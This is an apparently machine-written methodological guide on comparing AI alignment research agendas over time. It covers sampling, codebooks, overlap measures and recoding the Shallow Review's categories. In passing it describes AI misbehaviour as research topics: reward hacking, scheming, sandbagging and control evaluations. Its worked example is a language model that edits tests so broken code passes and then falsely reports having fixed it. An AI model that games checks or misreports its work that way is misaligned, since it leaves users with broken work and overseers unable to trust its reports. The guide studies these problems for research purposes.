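# How to compare research agendas and measure topic shifts in AI alignment

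## What a comparison of research agendas can show

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers regularly publish documents that set out problems they would like others to work on, and the early ones are now old enough to compare with recent ones. People usually make this comparison because of a claim that the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed which problems alignment researchers work on. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) made a strong version of this claim in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, writing that LLMs mark a paradigm shift and raise many new challenges that earlier collections of safety problems do not discuss. Gavin, introducing an index of the alignment work under way in 2023, wrote that the live agendas had "changed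 completely" in five years. Students who believe this claim have little reason to read anything from before 2020, and funders who believe it may stop paying for older lines of work.

Comparing an old agenda with a new one by their headings alone can exaggerate how much the topics have changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named five problems. Anwar and colleagues later named 18 challenges, and none of their headings repeats any of the five. But at least three of the five problems appear under those headings. Reward hacking (a system scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the score) and negative side effects (damage to things the objective leaves out) are both included in a challenge about LLM agents. Scalable oversight (supervising a system when proper checking takes too much time or money to do often) has a subsection under evaluation.

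The two documents also differ in ways that have little to do with language models. Anwar and colleagues divided their material more finely, into more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. They covered social and economic effects, which Amodei and colleagues set aside to focus on accidents. They also prioritized challenges they considered unambiguous and not speculative, so a problem may be missing because they thought it too speculative, regardless of how much work others were doing on it. Comparing only the headings doesn't separate these differences from those related to language models.

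### Terms

The meaning of "alignment" varies from list to list. Anwar and colleagues count a system as aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, even if it fails for lack of ability. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment as building models that represent and safely optimize human values that are hard to specify, and treats it as one of four areas of safety. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behavior. It also warns that authors in the field use definitions and classification schemes that are not equivalent. The disagreement is wider outside technical safety work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025)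 describes two research communities that both want aligned systems, though one treats alignment as a problem of control and the other as a problem of justice.

Researchers have to apply one definition to every list. Otherwise they will mistake a change in scope for a change in the field. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count using machine learning to defend computer networks as a safety problem, but most definitions of alignment would exclude it.

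A *research agenda* is a document in which authors set out the problems they think people should work on, usually with reasons. A *problem list* is the set of separate open problems that a reader extracts from an agenda. A *topic* is a category into which a study sorts papers or posts, and it is usually broader than a problem. For example, interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes internally, is a topic that contains dozens of problems.

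A *corpus* is the collection of documents that a study counts or analyses, and its boundaries strongly affect the results. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) took 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and, with the help of a language model, classed 2,182 of them as safety research. Roytburg and Miller covered almost the same years but took twelve conferences, including workshops. They filtered 102,329 papers by keyword and then by language model, which left 6,442 on safety or ethics, and 2,874 of those matched safety keywords alone. The two studies set different boundaries for "safety", so neither figure is a mistake. Both left out the online forums where much of the more theoretical alignment work appears.

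### The example lists

Four agendas serve as examples from here on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes five ways in which a machine learning system can cause accidents, most of them illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revises and expands the 2016 list and groups the problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *Foundational Challenges* (2024) covers only language models and sorts its 18 challenges into scientific understanding, development and deployment methods, and sociotechnical questions. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries and groups technical safety research into risk assessment, development, and control after deployment.

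### Agendas, papers and citations

Research agendas are evidence of what researchers say people in the field should work on. Papers, posts and staffed projects are evidence of what researchers do work on, and citations are evidence of what later researchers build on.

Research agendas and published papers can emphasize different topics because an agenda may favor neglected problems. Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem in their agenda for importance and for neglectedness, meaning how little research it receives. They gave adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) the middle mark for importance and the lowest for neglectedness, because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity got the same mark for importance and the highest for neglectedness. An author who reasons this way will promote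 cybersecurity more than robustness, and a reader who assumes the agenda reflects current activity will wrongly conclude that cybersecurity gets more research.

Some alignment work has no agenda. Gavin's index gives rough staff numbers for each line of work. The largest is about 1,000 full-time workers, for "prosaic alignment", which here means nudging a model toward good behavior by training on its outputs. Gavin called this "not really an agenda" and had not seen the organizations doing it state the theory behind it. The index puts about ten people on control evaluations, which test whether a set of safeguards would hold up against a deliberately misaligned model. The numbers are guesses, many with question marks, and the index carries a warning that it probably contains more than ten inaccurate claims. But the gap is about a hundredfold, so prosaic alignment would still be much larger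 even if the numbers were far off.

Citations are harder to interpret. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, finds a real case that fits each definition, and looks for aspects of the case that existing frameworks handle badly. It both builds on the older agenda and criticizes it, but a citation count would record only the citation. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead because they considered citations a noisy signal of how researchers receive each other's ideas.

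One of the three measures can rise while another falls. The invented numbers below illustrate this for safe exploration, the problem of how a system can try new actions without trying a disastrous one.

| Measure | 2016–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas that list the problem | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Papers on the problem, as a share of the corpus | 20 of 400 (5%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |
| Papers on the problem that cite a 2016–2019 agenda | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |

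Someone who reads only the agendas will report that interest in safe exploration has halved, while someone who counts papers will report growth in both number and share. The citations suggest that most of the new authors came to the problem by some other route. All three findings could be right, perhaps because safe exploration has become ordinary engineering, which nobody needs to advertise and which newcomers learn from other literature. A study that measures only one of the three should therefore limit its conclusion to what it measured.

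### Four kinds of change

Even within a single measure, "the problems changed" can mean several things.

In the simplest case, a problem gets a new name. Amodei and colleagues' "reward hacking" is close to Hendrycks and colleagues' "proxy gaming". Both terms cover a system that exploits a gap between the score it receives and the result people wanted. A program that matches words would report one problem dropped and one added. It would also miss a change when a name stays the same but its meaning shifts. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) gives the standard example from physics. Einstein kept Newton's word "mass", but Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. The meaning of "alignment" has not changed that much, but the definitions above show the same risk.

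Attention can also shift among problems that all stay on the list. In a fast-growing field, a topic's share of papers can fall sharply even if nobody stops working on it. In Silva's count, roughly 35 of the papers accepted in 2020 were about safety (0.5%), compared with about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4%). If agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason) had produced ten of those papers every year, its share of safety papers would have fallen from more than a quarter to less than 1%.

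A third possibility is that a problem is added or dropped. Additions are fairly easy to see, because authors like to point them out. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their robustness theme and parts of their alignment theme extend the 2016 list, and that other problems are new, such as unexpected capabilities that emerge in very large pretrained models. Dropped problems are much harder to see. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that the field has discarded some previously proposed problems, but did not say which. Gavin complained that the field has no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why, or of what they have renamed. A later list may omit a problem because its authors think the problem is solved, hopeless, speculative, out of scope or somebody else's job, and readers can rarely tell which from the list alone.

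Finally, researchers may pursue the same problem on new systems with new tools. Amodei and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn by trial and error from a reward) and supervised learning, but added that similar issues would probably arise for other kinds of AI. Side effects are one issue that did. In 2016 the example was a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box. They considered penalizing the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the world *sᵢ* and the initial state *s₀*. They called this very naive, since the robot would also resist changes made by nature or by other people, and went on to penalties that measure change against what would have happened had the robot stayed passive. In 2024 the example is an LLM agent that causes side effects because its instruction, written in ordinary English, leaves too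 much unsaid. The failure is recognizably the same, but the user has no reward formula to add a penalty to, so a remedy has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's training or a monitor that watches what the agent does.

### Which of these would be a deep shift

Anwar and colleagues speak of a paradigm shift, a phrase that comes from Kuhn. He used "paradigm" narrowly for a piece of research so successful that a whole community takes it as a model, and broadly for the theories, methods and values that the community's members share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the model suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. In a scientific revolution, an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part.

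In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn expected old and new paradigms to share many solvable problems during the transition, but with a "decisive difference in the modes of solution". The overlap between the lists of 2016 and 2024, whether large or small, therefore cannot show whether the paradigm changed. The fourth kind of change, which looks the mildest, may be the deepest if researchers now accept a different sort of thing as a solution.

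On this reading, renaming is not a shift, and reallocation is a change of priorities. Additions and departures count as deep when there are many of them and the old problems no longer make sense under the new approach, rather than having gone out of fashion. New systems and tools count as deep when the standard of success changes with them, for instance from a proof to a measured improvement on a test. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives some evidence of such a change. It reports that research based on experiments, or at least motivated by data, has come to dominate alignment, and that much of the experimental work is done on LLMs. But Amodei and colleagues were already looking for problems "ready for experimentation today" in 2016, and their argument did not involve language models. The experimental standard is therefore new compared with the agent-foundations work of those years, but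 not compared with their list.

Kuhn accepted that a discovery can overturn a paradigm for one group of researchers and not for another. He argued that X-rays did so for physicists who studied radiation, while astronomers could treat them as a mere addition to knowledge. A study of alignment should likewise specify whose problems it is tracking. It may also need to avoid Kuhn's vocabulary. When Gavin entered the field, colleagues warned that it was "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's term for a stage at which competing schools have not yet agreed on methods or basic assumptions. If they were right, language models had no old paradigm to replace, and "deep shift", with a stated definition, is a safer phrase than "paradigm shift".

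### Writing down what would refute the claim

With so many possible meanings, almost any result can be read afterwards as confirming the claim. The first step is therefore to write down the question, the periods and the result that would refute the claim, before anyone codes a list.

The research question has to specify one kind of change. Anwar and colleagues make a claim about added problems, which can be tested by taking the later problems and searching the earlier agendas for earlier versions of them. Gavin's remark is about turnover, so testing it also requires taking the earlier problems and searching for them in the later agendas. *Misalignment or misuse?* makes a statement about what researchers do, so agendas are the wrong evidence for it.

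The periods need as much care, because language models did not arrive on a single date. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. *Unsolved Problems*, from 2021, falls between them, but it already cites GPT-3 and traces new problems to large pretrained models. A cut at the end of 2022 would put its list in the "before" group and make the change look smaller than a cut at 2020 would. It also helps to have at least two points in time before the cut, to check whether a trend was already under way. If it was, the trend is poor evidence that language models caused the change.

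Silva gives an example of how to specify a refuting result, in a study of a related question: whether safety research takes racial harm into account. Silva states three expectations and the finding that would refute each. One is that researchers will describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety matter, which would be refuted if the papers used safety terms. Only 3 of 254 race-focused papers did. Another would be refuted if safety research relied on evidence from participants, deployments or audits "at rates near those of ethics research". This test is weaker because readers can disagree afterwards about what counts as near.

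Numerical thresholds avoid most of that argument. For the claim about additions, a study might say that a later challenge has an ancestor if an earlier agenda describes the same failure under any name. The claim would fail if fewer than 6 of the 18 challenges lacked an ancestor, be supported if 12 or more did, and otherwise be undecided. These thresholds are a matter of judgment. Coders should also run the same search between two agendas from the same period as a baseline. If those differ as much as an early and a late agenda do, the gap is no evidence of change over time. Researchers should record all of this in a dated file, preferably a public one, along with the definition of alignment that the coders will use.

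## Choosing the lists and cutting them into comparable problems

Once the question and the periods are written down, the next step is to choose which agendas to read. The best-known document from each period makes a poor sample. People often still cite an old agenda because they still work on its problems, so a comparison of famous agendas will tend to show continuity.

### Drawing the sample

Researchers first have to define a population, the full set of documents their conclusion is meant to cover. For the claim about language models, it might be public documents in English, from 2016–2019 or 2023–2025, whose authors list at least three open technical problems in alignment and ask others to work on them. The minimum of three excludes papers that introduce a single problem, and the requirement to ask others excludes progress reports and personal plans, such as Byrnes's *My AGI safety research*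 (2026), the latest in a series of posts on his past year and plans for the next. Other definitions would also work, as long as researchers apply the same one to both periods.

The search should also cover the same kinds of sources for both periods, such as forum tags, the websites of funders and laboratories, and conference proceedings. Working backward from the references of recent documents mostly turns up the old agendas that people still remember, and it can miss a period entirely. For example, Song and colleagues name 13 frameworks that they drew on for the *Singapore Consensus*, and none is older than 2021.

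Forum tags have the opposite problem and return too much. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, files Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) under "Research Agendas". Garg collected projects from four training fellowships and labeled them by theme, which gives useful evidence about where mentors expect to spend their time. But Garg calls such projects "more like a bet than a menu", and an agenda is closer to a menu because it can include problems that nobody has yet agreed to work on.

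Researchers should record every document they reject and the rule that excluded it. If the search returns more agendas than they can read, they should draw a random sample within each type and period, because picking the "important" ones would let fame influence the selection again.

### Matching documents by type

A survey is meant to cover existing work, while a manifesto promotes the few problems its authors think matter most. If the early sample consists of manifestos and the late one of surveys, the late lists will be longer and contain more routine work, even if researchers are doing the same things as before.

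A sample of manifestos could easily miss prosaic alignment, a large line of work that has no agenda. Gavin's 2023 index includes it, as does the annual survey that grew out of the index, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, whose later editions call it iterative alignment. Comparing an early manifesto with a late survey would therefore make one of the largest activities in the field look new.

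Other types of document also favor certain problems. A funding call lists work that a grant can pay for, a laboratory agenda favors problems that suit the laboratory's staff and models, and a consensus statement keeps what its participants can accept. For example, Song and colleagues sent a draft to everyone at their conference and revised it over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement, so a problem that many participants thought misguided probably had little chance of being included.

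The remedy is to compare funding calls with funding calls and surveys with surveys. If a document type exists in only one period, it should stay out of the before-and-after comparison. Where a mismatch is unavoidable, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the two types within the same period. Suppose an early manifesto and a late survey share 20% of their problems, and a late manifesto and the same survey share 25%. Most of the 80% gap between the first pair would then appear even between documents from the same period, which differ by 75%.

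For each document, coders should record the publication date, the period it covers, the authors and their affiliations, the type, the stated purpose and scope, and the earlier documents it draws on. The publication date and the period covered can differ. The 2025 *Shallow Review* came out in mid-December 2025 but covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Coders will also need the authors and purpose later, to correct for the incentives of the people who write agendas.

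### Agendas that draw on one another

The *Singapore Consensus* is partly a summary of other agendas, but most ways of counting agendas treat each one as separate evidence. Song and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of research proposals from 13 frameworks and the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed scientific review. The frameworks include a British government funding call, statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academic surveys, a database of risks and American government guidelines. They also include *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *Foundational Challenges*, so two of the four example agendas used here are sources for a third.

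Some of the frameworks also share contributors. Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who wrote *Unsolved Problems* with two others, contributed to the *Consensus*. Bengio and Song were on the committee that planned the *Consensus* and had co-written another of the 13 frameworks.

Counting the *Consensus* alongside its sources therefore counts some opinions twice. Also including *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an update of the first edition, can count them three times. Suppose a sample of eight recent agendas contains *Foundational Challenges*, both editions of the *Consensus* and five unrelated documents. If *Foundational Challenges* raises a problem that both editions repeat and no other document mentions, the problem appears in three of eight agendas, or 38%. If the three related documents count as one, it appears in one of six, or 17%.

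When Song and colleagues merged the wording of the frameworks, they wrote their own glossary because the sources' definitions were not equivalent. A problem may therefore be wider or narrower in the *Consensus* than in the framework it came from, so coders who want to know what Anwar and colleagues meant have to read the original paper.

Which documents to keep depends on the question. The separate sources are better evidence of what different groups thought independently, while the *Consensus* better shows what a large international group could agree on. Researchers can also run the analysis twice, once with the *Consensus* and once with its sources. Each document's record should show its links to the others, as in this extract.

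| Document | Type | Purpose | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Consensus statement | Help scientists and policymakers talk to each other | 13 frameworks and the *International AI Safety Report* |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Consensus statement | Drive investment in safety research | The 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report* and recent frameworks |
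| *Shallow Review*, 2025 | Survey | Help people look up current work | The 2024 edition and a new search |
| Byrnes | Personal plan | Review one year's work and plan the next | The previous year's post |

Successive editions are still useful for checking whether one person or group changed course, because they hold the type of document constant, and in Byrnes's case the author as well. But they make agendas look more stable than they are, because writers reuse text. Byrnes labels the background section of the 2026 post as copied from the previous year with minor updates.

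### What counts as one problem

Once the sample is fixed, coders turn each document into a list of problems. A workable rule is to count two problems as separate if someone could solve one without solving the other. Reward hacking and negative side effects are separate under this rule, since a cleaning robot that never games its score could still knock over a vase.

Many recent lists name methods instead of problems. The *Shallow Review* groups research into an agenda when the work shares methods, aims, or a set of leaders and collaborators. One entry is "Debate," a method in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. It addresses a problem close to "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems* (2016), but coders who copy the entry as "Debate" will find no match there. They should record the problem as the unit and keep the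 method in a separate column.

Agendas also mix problems with examples and remarks. The risk assessment chapter of the 2026 *Consensus* contains all three, and the table shows one way to sort some of them.

| What the text contains | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Assessing the severity and likelihood of harm from AI | Theme |
| Evaluating AI systems so that the results hold outside the laboratory | Problem, under that theme |
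| Building benchmarks that test safety in many languages | Sub-problem |
| Improving the documentation and reproducibility of benchmarks | Sub-problem |
| A benchmark based on how long software tasks take people | Example, not counted |
| The remark that developers game and saturate new benchmarks | Evidence that the problem exists, not counted |

The hierarchy has three levels (themes, problems and sub-problems), though two are enough for short agendas. The codebook, the written rules that coders follow, should define these levels independently of any one document's headings, because authors use headings differently. Amodei and colleagues did not group their problems, while Anwar and colleagues used three levels. Each sub-problem belongs to only one problem. A problem without sub-problems counts as a single item at the lowest level, because otherwise short agendas would be left out of the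 detailed comparison.

An agenda may also mention the same problem several times. The 2026 *Consensus* has a section on research priorities for policymakers, which regroups the main report's material under seven policy areas. The subsection on the safety of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) comes up under four of them: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and open-weight models. Someone extracting problems page by page could record it five times. Coders should extract it once, from the main report, and note the policy areas as attributes.

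They should also store the exact passage each item comes from, especially if they use a language model to help extract the items. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a representative of AE Studio, one of the organizations covered, reported that the three publications listed for it had working links but invented titles. A critique in the same entry linked to a placeholder address. These errors got through even though the compilers had used language models only for narrow tasks and had reviewed the results.

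### The level of detail can decide the answer

The Jaccard index is a common measure of the overlap between two lists. It divides the number of items that lists *A* and *B* share by the number of distinct items in both together:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If an early and a late agenda each have four themes and share three of them, they have 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 distinct themes, so *J* = 3/5 = 0.60. Suppose the same two documents are instead divided into problems, one level below themes. If the early one has 5 problems, the late one has 20, and they share 3, there are 5 + 20 − 3 = 22 distinct problems, so *J* = 3/22 = 0.14. Two writers could therefore calculate *J* correctly and still disagree about whether little or almost everything changed, because one compared themes and the other compared problems.

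The lower figure is partly a result of the lists' unequal lengths. Even if all five early problems had survived, the index would have been only 5/20 = 0.25. The index cannot exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one, which is 5/18 = 0.28 for the five problems of 2016 and the 18 challenges of 2024. Readers therefore need the length of each list and the number of shared items as well as the index. Other overlap measures handle unequal lengths better.

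Three problems from the 2016 agenda clearly reappear in the 2024 agenda, but two of them fall under a single challenge there. Counting from the 2016 list therefore gives three matches, while counting from the 2024 list gives two. The formula takes only one count, so coders have to split the broad challenge into its parts or merge the two older problems before calculating.

Coders who compare only top-level areas can mistake a reorganized topic for a new one, as the two editions of the *Singapore Consensus* show. The 2025 edition has three main areas, and the 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience. The index is therefore 3/4 = 0.75, and the study would report a new theme. But societal resilience was already a subsection of the control area in 2025, as was monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, which is now part of the new area. The 2026 edition explains that resilience became a separate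 area because misuse and malfunctions had grown and prevention was not enough. This is good evidence that priorities changed, but not that a new problem had been found.

Each edition has 13 subsections. Matching them by heading gives 11 pairs and an index of 11/15 = 0.73, almost the same as at the top level. One of the two unmatched 2026 subsections covers infrastructure for AI agents, but the 2025 edition already cites a paper called *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, so a full reading might find more overlap. A safe rule is to call a problem new only if it is missing from every level of the earlier document.

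Researchers should choose the main level before they see any results and report the others beside it, because a single index cannot show whether the levels disagree. If they do, as in the example with 0.60 and 0.14, the broad themes lasted while the specific problems under them changed or multiplied.

### The changing categories of the *Shallow Review*

The number of links in the *Shallow Review* depends on how hard its compilers searched as well as on the size of the field, although the series seems well suited to measuring change because it publishes the same type of document each year. The 2023 edition has about 200 links to papers, posts and organizations, the 2024 edition about 300, and the 2025 edition about 800. The compilers warn against reading this increase as growth in the field alone, writing in *Methodology*, the notes to the 2025 edition, "We looked harder and the field has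 grown."

Their estimate of growth, around 20% a year, allows a rough division between the two causes. If links had grown at that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have become 360, not 800. Growth would then account for about 60 of the 500 additional links, and the search and inclusion rules would account for the rest. The split is approximate because researchers may also have published more per person.

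The search changed a great deal between the 2024 and 2025 editions. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the compilers spent about an hour on each entry and reviewed the top 100 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. They gave their inclusion criterion as "vibes". For 2025, they spent about two hours on each entry and systematically searched paper abstracts for terms such as "AI alignment". They collected more than 3,000 candidate links, filtered them with a language model, and checked the rest by hand.

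The compilers also changed the categories. Earlier editions separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them. In the 2025 edition, the main division is between black-box work, which concerns a model's behavior, and white-box work, which concerns its internals. The compilers split and merged many agendas too, and they describe the scheme as specific to that year. The table shows five lines of work before and after the change.

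| Line of work | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | Understand existing models | Evals, now a top-level section |
| Breaking a model's activity into interpretable features | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
| Odd behavior, such as failures on particular words | Understand existing models | Black-box safety |
| Iterative alignment | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
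| Byrnes's research on social instincts | Control the thing | Safety by construction |

The contents of the old "understand" category are now spread across three new ones, so relabeling can't convert one scheme into the other. Splitting an entry also makes its topic appear to grow. Evaluations had three entries in 2024 and have 12 in 2025, including separate ones for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). But the 2024 edition already listed papers on both under its general evaluations entry.

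An agenda's removal from a list can also mislead, because work on it may continue. Byrnes pointed out in a comment that the 2024 edition had dropped the previous year's "Social-instinct AGI" entry, and the compilers restored it. In 2025 the closest entry is called "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Someone comparing the lists could record a departure, a return and a new arrival, although Byrnes reports working on the same main threat model since 2019. The 2024 edition also put the agent foundations team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas, with a note that some of the people listed there had continued elsewhere. That team had closed, but the 2025 edition has an agent foundations entry with ten publications.

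There appears to be no 2026 edition as of early December 2026. One of the compilers wrote that they were considering replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated version. Saving dated copies would then be even more important, because the compilers would otherwise overwrite the earlier categories as they revised them.

### Recoding in both directions

When the categories change between editions, coders should classify every edition under both schemes. They place the 2025 entries in the 2024 categories and vice versa, using the descriptions and listed papers and ignoring the original headings. Each scheme also needs a category for work that fits nowhere else, because research that began in 2025 may have no place in the older scheme. The number of such cases is a useful measure of novelty.

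Suppose the 12 evaluation entries from 2025 merge into four under the older scheme, and the three from 2024 split into ten under the newer one. The count then rises from three to four under the older scheme and from ten to 12 under the newer one. Both increases are modest, so the published rise from three to 12 comes mostly from splitting entries more finely. If the two comparisons had given conflicting results, the finding would depend on the scheme, and the study should report both figures.

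Another check is to compare editions using a fixed set of categories from outside the series. The compilers assigned the agendas in both the 2024 and 2025 editions to a list of core alignment problems that the researcher davidad published in 2023. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction or shutdown. Counting the 2024 assignments the same way would give a comparison that does not depend on the new top-level division. The assignments are the compilers' best guesses, and one agenda can count toward several problems.

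Even fixed categories need checking for changed labels. The compilers also rate how difficult a version of the alignment problem each agenda is meant for, using a scale by the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2024 they called the easiest case "optimistic" and noted that Ngo called it "average". In the 2025 entries, Arb Research, the organization behind the review, uses "average". The label for iterative alignment therefore changes from "optimistic" to "average", so an automated comparison of the labels would wrongly suggest that its supporters had become less hopeful.

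To correct for a more thorough search in 2025, researchers have to either apply that search to the 2024 period or restrict both years to a source they can sample identically, because recoding cannot remove this difference. The first option is feasible because the compilers published their code and data. For the second, researchers could take the 100 highest-rated Alignment Forum posts from each year and code them under both schemes.

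## Coding the problems and checking that coders agree

After extracting the problems from each agenda, coders have to decide which ones are the same. Careful readers often disagree about this, so the study needs a detailed codebook. It also needs a second coder to check whether the rules work for someone other than the person who wrote them.

### Where the categories come from

Researchers can fix the categories before they start reading (deductive coding) or build them from the texts as they go (inductive coding). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used both approaches to compare 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. For the main comparison, they adapted broad categories of risk from earlier publications and refined narrower ones over three rounds. One author then assigned each paper up to three of the narrower categories. For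 an analysis of 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine the two, they used a language model, which created 94 codes from scratch and grouped them into 15 themes.

Fixed categories are easier to apply consistently, but they miss any problem that isn't on the list. Inductive coding avoids this, though the result can depend on the reading order. The language model read the 163 papers one at a time, with instructions to reuse an existing code even if its definition fitted only loosely. Under that rule, the first few papers supply many of the categories for the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reduced the effect by shuffling the papers and having the model read them all again with the complete codebook.

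Shuffling the agendas matters even more in a comparison over time. Coders who read them in chronological order will tend to fit problems from 2024 into categories from 2016, and so will find more continuity than there is.

Combining the two approaches works well for agendas. Researchers draft categories from a few agendas in each period and add an "other" category, where coders describe the problem in their own words. If several of these descriptions are about the same problem, it becomes a new category, and the coders recheck the documents they have already coded.

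### Writing the definitions

Each category needs a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and decisions on the boundary cases coders are likely to meet. An entry for reward hacking might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | A system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score |
| Include | Exploiting flaws in a reward formula, an automated test or a human rater's judgment, under any name |
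| Exclude | Damage done on the way to a goal that the system really achieves (side effects); an outsider altering the score (attacks) |
| Boundary case: a chatbot flatters its users | Include if the agenda blames training on users' or raters' approval; otherwise use "other" |
| Boundary case: a system alters the mechanism that calculates its score | Include, and note it in the comments |

The exclusions are there because published lists divide this area differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have one category for reward hacking and specification gaming (97 uses) and another for wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal (six uses). A third category, under a different broad heading, covers misspecified or misidentified goals and rewards (145 uses). A paper about an agent that exploits a badly designed reward could go in the first or the third. davidad's *A list of core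 AI safety problems* (2023) puts specification gaming and reward hacking under a single problem, that human values are fragile and hard to specify. Two studies of the same papers could therefore report very different amounts of work on reward hacking.

A codebook also needs rules for doubtful cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a complete example for scoring alignment papers on practices such as openness and independent checking. Coders may use only the paper, its appendices and material the authors link to. They may not rely on the authors' reputation, and they must write a short justification for every score. When the evidence is ambiguous, they give the lower score.

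Counting every doubtful match between two agendas as no match can distort a study of change. Vague agendas will seem to share fewer problems with the others, and if the older ones are vaguer, the rule will make problems in the later ones look newer. It is safer to mark doubtful matches and calculate the result with and without them.

Other coding rules can predetermine a study's result. In Silva's codebook, research on resistance to adversarial inputs counts as reliability research if the system is a narrow vision model, and as safety research if it is a language model or an agent. This suits Silva's purpose of applying the definition of safety that leading AI developers now use. But in a study of whether language models changed the problems researchers study, the same rule would count an old failure as a new safety problem whenever someone tested it on a language model.

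Silva acknowledges a similar difficulty. The rules usually place social bias in language models under ethics, so the finding that research on race gets classified as ethics is partly true by construction. Silva therefore also measured things that do not depend on the classification, such as the words an abstract uses for the harm. Before coding, researchers should check their own rules and note which findings those rules could produce whatever the documents contain.

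### Separate fields for problem, system and method

The simplest protection is to code the failure mode, the type of system and the method in separate fields. The failure mode is what goes wrong, such as a system hiding its goals from the people who supervise it. The type of system might be a reinforcement learning agent or a language model, and the method is the proposed response to the failure. If a later agenda has the same failure mode but a different type of system and method, researchers are working on an old problem with new systems and tools.

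Many classification schemes mix these up, including the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which names many of its entries after methods. Silva records methods and types of evidence in separate fields, but the list of research areas still includes both methods, such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and failures, such as scheming and deception. A paper that red-teams a model for signs of deception fits both areas. The codebook allows a secondary area, but the published counts use only the primary one. They show 422 papers on red-teaming and 14 on scheming and deception, and some of the 422 may also be about deception.

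### Reward hacking in a game and in a language model

Suppose a 2016 agenda describes an agent in a racing game that drives in circles to collect bonus points and never finishes the race, and a 2025 agenda describes a language model that is supposed to fix a program but edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The coders would record the two problems as follows.

| Field | Racing agent | Language model |
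|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | High score that defeats the purpose of the score | High score that defeats the purpose of the score |
| Type of system | Reinforcement learning agent in a game | Language model that writes and runs code |
| Source of the score | Points set by the game's designers | Automated tests |
| Proposed method | Redesign the reward | Monitor the model's written reasoning |

Using four fields instead of one lets coders identify when the same problem has moved to a new kind of system. With only one field, they might write "faulty rewards in games" and "test tampering by coding agents", and count one problem as dropped and another as added.

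A designer could fix the points in the racing game without helping the language model, but under the rule for splitting problems, that is not enough to make them separate problems. The fix would repair only one game, and the agenda asks how to prevent reward hacking in general. It is harder to say whether general solutions for game-playing agents would also work for language models. Some might, such as ways of designing scores that leave less to exploit. Monitoring a language model's written reasoning would not carry over to the racing agent, because the agent does not write any.

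On balance, it makes sense to count them as one problem, because the same definition fits both without mentioning either system. If the solution sought in an agenda is specific to language models, coders can record that as a sub-problem. Some readers will prefer to split them, so the study should report how much splitting them would change the result.

The language model might also falsely tell the user that it has repaired the program. This deception is a second failure mode that doesn't occur in the racing game, so it needs its own entry. With only one entry for the whole case, coders would have to either label it old and miss the deception, or label it new and miss the reward hacking it shares with the racing game.

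### How the choice of list affects the result

Coders tend to anchor on the first list of problems they learned and see new material in its terms. Even if they resist this, the list limits what they can record. They therefore miss new problems when they apply an old list to new work, and some old problems when they apply a new list to old work.

The mapping of 2025 agendas onto davidad's "orthodox" list of 13 problems shows the first effect. The website for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives these totals for six of the problems.

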